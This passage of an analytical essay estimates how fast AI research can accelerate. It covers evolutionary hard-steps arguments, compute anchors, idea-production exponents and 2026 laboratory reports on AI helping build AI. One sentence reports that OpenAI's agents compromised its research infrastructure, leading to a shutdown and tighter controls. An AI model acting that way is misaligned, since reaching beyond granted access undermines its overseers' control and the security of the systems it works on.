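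The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but animals with a common ancestor are independent only in what they evolved after their lineages split. Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Eyes also depend on a shared inheritance. They evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. If the worm-like ancestor's nervous system had some equally useful and extremely improbable feature, every clever animal on Earth would have benefited from it, and we would see several apparently separate successes that all depended on the same lucky event.

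The brains of crows and apes evolved some different features but also share inherited components. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes cell populations in the forebrain that are shared across vertebrates despite large differences in anatomy. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026) cites studies in which most inhibitory neurons are alike in birds and mammals, but the main excitatory neurons of the forebrain have diverged. The octopus is a better test of whether intelligence evolved independently because its lineage separated much earlier.

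It is also uncertain whether these animals have the same kind of intelligence as humans. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the popular view that intelligence is a general computing capacity, separable from the senses and movement, that expanded independently in several lineages. Shulman and Bostrom also question whether an octopus's or a crow's way of thinking could scale up. Chess programs beat people decades ago, but nobody could turn their methods into general intelligence.

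With those reservations, the animals are good evidence that evolving crow-like intelligence from a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily hard. They don't show how hard it was to evolve the simple nervous system, or to get from crow-like intelligence to human intelligence.

### Six million years since the chimpanzees

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago, and the time since then is little more than 0.1% of Earth's history. Under the hard-steps model, it is only partly right to conclude from this that the last stretch towards human intelligence was easy.

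Take seven hard steps, with the appearance of human intelligence as the last. Given that the last one happened just now, the other six are scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The expected number of them in the most recent 6 million years is

6 × 6/4,500 = 0.008,

so there is less than a 1% chance that even one of them falls there. The short interval is strong evidence against a long series of hard steps between apes and people. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one.

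The last step to human intelligence could still have been arbitrarily hard. In the model, a hard step happens instantly, and almost all the time is spent waiting for it. Clever animals may have existed for hundreds of millions of years before one line of apes took that last step. The 6 million years is the time since our nearest surviving relatives branched off, and it would be just as short if the step had been a million times less likely.

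Watson does count the combination of traits that separates humans from other apes as an unlikely step, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues are less sure that human-like intelligence evolved only once. They suggest that it may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious candidate, though the cause of their extinction is still disputed. Even if Neanderthals were as intelligent as we are, they shared most of their evolution with us, so they would show only that the last few hundred thousand years of our evolution did not include the difficult step.

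Shulman thinks that if there was at most one hard step after the apes, AI at the level of a chimpanzee or a mouse might give little warning of human-level AI. That is possible, but a step that was hard for evolution could take engineers a great deal of work or hardly any.

### Evolution's search and the engineer's

The third claim in the argument is that what is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Most of the candidate hard steps have little to do with designing intelligence. AI developers don't have to invent the cell nucleus or wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere, so we would learn little about the cost of the next AI model even from a definite answer about the origin of eukaryotes.

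Some things that are hard for evolution are fairly easy for people. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Evolution works through small random changes to what already exists, and each change must help the organism survive, or at least not harm it too much. Engineers can use theory and plan several steps ahead, but they have much less time and far fewer trials. If foresight usually speeds up a search, the effort evolution needed is an upper bound on the effort engineers need.

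Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate that bound by calculating how much computation it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems. About 10^19 insects are alive at once. At a generous 100,000 neurons each, they have 10^24 neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes between about one and about 10^10 operations per second, depending on how much detail matters. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required computing speed by another billion.

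They put the result at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year, though the figures they list give about 10^34 for the lower end. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Computing power had been growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, and another century at that pace would have increased it by a factor of about 10^15, enough to reach only the bottom of the stated range.

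Engineers would need less computation if they avoided evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it often selected against bigger brains because they use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding these inefficiencies could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but saw no good way to estimate the reduction. Observer selection could also mean that far more computation is needed. The calculation covers one replay of Earth's history, and if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, an engineer should expect to need about a million replays.

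Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines used a similar estimate, the evolution anchor, as the largest of several guesses at the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. It came to about 10^41 operations, within the range implied by a year of computing at Shulman and Bostrom's speeds, and she gave it a weight of 10%. The estimate now looks far too high as a prediction of the computation needed for many abilities. No training run has come close to 10^41 operations, but models have already outscored human experts on many technical tests. Developers had a shortcut that evolution lacked, since they could train their models on what people had already written.

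Comparing speeds works no better than comparing totals. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calculated that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times as fast as that of nervous systems did during our evolution. We can't reliably estimate AI's timetable by dividing evolution's by ten million, because evolution's timetable comes from a planet where it succeeded. If success was rare, a typical planet would have taken far longer. Intelligence also needs more than capacity, as Moravec's account of slow progress in robotics suggests.

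When Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, machines were so far from general intelligence that evolution was one of the few sources of evidence about whether anyone could build it. Shulman's slides already listed progress in AI as a separate source, and it has since become much better evidence than evolution. Once a machine can do something, we no longer need an animal to show that it is possible. Observer selection also hardly affects this evidence, because people would still exist if AI research had made no progress.

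The evolutionary argument still has some use where machines lag behind animals, as they do at moving around a cluttered home and handling objects. Many animals with small brains move easily through complicated surroundings, and this skill evolved separately in several lineages, so observer selection gives us little reason to doubt that modest hardware is enough. But how much research it will take to build a robot that can do the same depends on engineers and their budgets. Evolution on Earth has produced no example of intelligence beyond the human level.

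## Records of research inputs and results

Most of the evidence so far leaves out what engineers spent. Economists and AI companies have some records of research spending, and comparing these with records of progress supports firmer conclusions about difficulty. But when spending and progress both grow steadily, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if spending suddenly changed.

### The idea-production law

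The standard law for this purpose comes from Charles Jones, whose model of innovation came up in the first section. Here A stands for the efficiency of AI algorithms, not for capability as a whole. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the computation, A doubles. R again stands for research inputs, and θ is a constant:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ.

The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace responds to inputs. Doubling the inputs doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 23% if λ is 0.3, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same inputs produce half the percentage growth once A has doubled. Unlike the earlier equation dA/dt = R/d(A), this law specifies how difficulty depends on A and allows for diminishing returns to inputs.

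Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, θ × R^λ/A^β. Suppose A has grown at a steady rate g_A while inputs grew at a steady rate g_R. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so λg_R = βg_A, and

λ/β = g_A/g_R.

We can work out this ratio from a record of steady growth, but not either exponent, because any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits the record if we choose θ to match. In the table, inputs and efficiency both double every year until year 0. Inputs then jump tenfold and go on doubling from the higher level.

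| Year | Inputs | Efficiency if λ = β = 1 | Efficiency if λ = β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1, then 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 31 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 71 | 28 |

Nobody could tell the two cases apart from records up to year 0, however long those records were. The jump at first multiplies the growth rate by 10 when the exponents are 1 and by 10^0.3, or about 2, in the other case. Without the jump, efficiency would have been 8 in year 3. In both cases, efficiency eventually settles at ten times its old path, but gets there much sooner when the exponents are 1.

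We could also distinguish the two cases if inputs stopped growing. If that happened at year 0, efficiency after five years would be about 4.5 with exponents of 1 and about 11 with exponents of 0.3, compared with 32 if inputs had kept doubling. Progress would slow more with exponents of 1 because, although extra inputs help more in that case, ideas also get harder to find faster.

The ratio λ/β matters for recursive self-improvement. If AI did all the research, and inputs grew in proportion to A, the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress would speed up if the ratio were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. How sharply it sped up would depend on the difference λ − β. With λ = 2 and β = 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes growth ten times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is the same, but the same gain only about doubles the growth rate.

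### Estimates from the economy and from software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the exponents from real records in several ways. One record covers the US economy from 1948 to 2014, with productivity as A and the number of researchers as R. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a λ/β of about 0.27. A full statistical model gave about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is assumed to be positive.

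The separate exponents were much less certain. The best estimate of λ was 1.33 (standard error 0.82), and the best estimate of β was 5.42 (standard error about 2.5). The two series had a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculated that, because of this correlation, 67 years of data gave only about as much information for telling the exponents apart as three independent observations would. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

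The chess program Stockfish gave clearer results because its inputs and efficiency were much less closely correlated. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests run each day on Stockfish's shared testing platform as the input. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, both with standard errors below 0.1. The resulting ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true ratio could still be slightly above 1. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4 instead, because Stockfish was not growing steadily enough for that method to work.

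However, Stockfish's inputs were not assigned at random. Developers may run more tests when they expect to find improvements, in which case good prospects would cause both the testing and the progress. Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that changes the inputs and affects progress only through them, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing one.

For four other kinds of software, they had little more than an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers. They combined these with broad prior beliefs about the exponents. The table gives their median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

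| Field | λ/β | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.4 (0.3–6.0) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.5 (0.3–6.7) | 1.0 (0.2–3.9) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 2.1 (0.4–11.3) | 0.6 (0.1–2.9) |
| Linear programming | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.3 (0.2–5.8) | 1.3 (0.3–5.0) |

In computer vision, the top of the interval for the ratio is about three times the bottom, while for each exponent it is about twenty times. We would expect this if the data mostly identify the ratio. The data end in 2022 at the latest, so the estimates may not apply to reasoning models.

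All these figures also depend on what counts as an input. For a chess program, the input could be the handful of people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. A new field's core group often grows much faster than the wider one, and if measured inputs grow twice as fast, the estimated ratio halves. The choice is now harder for AI companies, because their inputs include work done by AI.

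### Separating algorithms from computing power

Even the growth of A is uncertain for today's AI. New models usually have better algorithms and more training computation than old ones, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues got around this by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same algorithms and data. Within such a family, differences in capability should come from computation alone. They used the equation

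C = k log F + b,

where C is capability on the scale that puts WinoGrande at 0, F is training computation and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The slope within a family gives k. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series and with four models each, and the average k was 0.168.

With k known, they could calculate b for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The log F needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which is about a sixfold reduction in computation.

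| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in computation needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold one, mostly because k is uncertain. If k is low, extra computation accounts for less of the models' progress and algorithms account for more. The formula also divides by k inside an exponential, which magnifies the difference. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range from 3-fold to 40-fold.

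The method also assumes that k is the same at every scale. If a new algorithm saves more computation in large training runs than in small ones, no single number describes its efficiency. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test the assumption in detail.

Such a wide range makes the ratio of the exponents very uncertain. Suppose research inputs tripled every year. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would imply a λ/β of log 6/log 3, or about 1.6. With no gain the ratio would be 0, and with a 50-fold gain it would be about 3.6. The data would be compatible with both self-improvement that speeds up and self-improvement that fizzles out.

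### Labour and computing power for experiments

Research inputs include people's work and the computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this equation, AI that quadruples the labour makes progress about 2.1 times as fast if computing power stays the same. If research instead needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, and a company already has the right balance, the extra labour does not speed up progress.

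| How the inputs combine | Pace with 4 times the labour | Pace with 4 times the computing power | Pace with 4 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last column is the same in every row, so a company that always expands both inputs together produces a record that fits all three rows. That record can't show whether computing power would hold back a large increase in AI labour. As with λ and β, finding out requires the inputs to change separately.

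Two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discuss this uncertainty in a research note for METR (2026). Among the reasons an acceleration might not last, they list shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running AI. They find that the evidence for each is not overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The most uncertain link in their model is how much faster algorithms improve as AI gets better.

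### The laboratories' reports of 2026

In 2026 the leading laboratories began to publish figures on AI's part in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows rapid growth in one input, the running time of the company's coding agents. Before June, the agents ran for less time in total than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. That growth might have let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

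OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports inputs, process and outputs separately. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. Agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

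These success rates don't translate directly into research speed. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as agents improve. The remaining work also limits the gain. If agents did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

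In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

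Anthropic reported the fastest change. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

In an outside assessment, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025.

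Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. But computing power for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more of it. Under the equation with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, labour would then account for only 55% of the speed-up that METR credits to AI, or 44% rather than 80%.

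Whether 44% or 80% is the better figure depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. But a regulator who wants to know what a limit on computing power would do needs to count the effect of computing power separately.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI and Anthropic may have benefited from the same advance in training, with Anthropic getting there later. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Google reported steady progress despite heavy use of AI, which fits this explanation but could also mean that Google's agents were less useful than Anthropic's.

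The cause of a speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than computing power or other inputs. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

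Asking researchers how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for such records. According to *wunan's shortform*, Anthropic reported that heavy users estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times. wunan doubted the figure because an earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate AI's help. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

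### Steady progress with growing AI help

Google's report could mean that AI contributes little to research, or that AI contributes more each year while the problems get harder. If AI multiplies a company's other inputs by a factor h, the growth rate of A is θ × (hR)^λ/A^β. The table gives an example of each explanation, with efficiency and other inputs both doubling every year and λ equal to 1. In the first, AI never helps, so h stays at 1, and β is 1. In the second, h also doubles every year and β is 2.

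| Year | Efficiency in both cases | Other inputs in both cases | h with little help | h with more help and harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Efficiency, staff and computing power are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case is real. But if the company lost its AI tools in year 3, nothing would change in the first case, while growth would fall to an eighth of its previous rate in the second. In the second case, Kavukcuoglu could rightly call AI's help a major factor even though the company's progress had never sped up.

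Records of AI use do not measure h. OpenAI's spending per researcher rose from about $150 a day in July to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, so both the amount and the quality of the input may have changed. Agents can also run for many hours on work that adds little. Naam's figures imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which makes a small h plausible. But a researcher who can check results with little effort may still benefit a lot from an agent that often fails.

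### Experiments that vary the inputs

A company could measure how much AI helps its research by assigning tools to teams at random. Some teams would get the newest agents, some would get last year's, and some would get none. Judges who did not know which team had which tools would then assess the results. Letting teams choose their own tools would make the comparison less reliable, because the keenest AI users may work faster anyway or choose projects that suit AI.

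Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose the natural logarithms of completion times have a standard deviation of 1. A company would then need about 33 projects per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of speed at the usual 5% significance level, and about 470 per group to detect a 20% speed-up.

The projects should also be long. In a 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would triple in pace before 2029, and 10 forecasters with strong general records gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts moved to 20.5% and the forecasters to 18%. Both groups thought they would learn little from better-than-human scores on day-long tasks.

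The trial will also understate AI's help if teams without agents can use discoveries and code from teams with agents. It will overstate the help at first if the teams without agents have forgotten how to work without them. Keeping the groups apart for several months would reduce both problems, but a company racing its competitors may not want to do that.

The trial would measure the effect of AI on the pace of research, which is h^λ in the law. A threefold effect could come from tripling the inputs with λ = 1 or from multiplying them by about 39 with λ = 0.3. To separate h from λ, the company could also assign extra staff and computing power at random. Varying computing power on its own would show which row of the earlier table is closest to the truth. However, λ may be lower for a whole company than for a single team, because teams duplicate each other's work.

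OpenAI accidentally ran something close to such an experiment. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it restricted the Astra model further, and over the following week the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of that fall. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls are introduced. A planned experiment would have to limit a team's total computing power, not just its use of one model, and track the team's results long enough to see delayed effects.

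Companies could measure A much more precisely than Ho and colleagues could from public data. Each year they could train small models of several sizes with last year's algorithms and this year's, and compare how much computation each year's algorithms need to reach the same capability. This would give a direct estimate of the yearly gain and show whether it depends on scale.

With these measurements, the steady record would be much more informative. In the last example, other inputs and efficiency both grew eightfold in three years. If trials showed that AI had multiplied the inputs by another factor of eight, total effective inputs would have grown 64-fold, and β would be twice λ. If trials showed that AI had not helped, β would equal λ.
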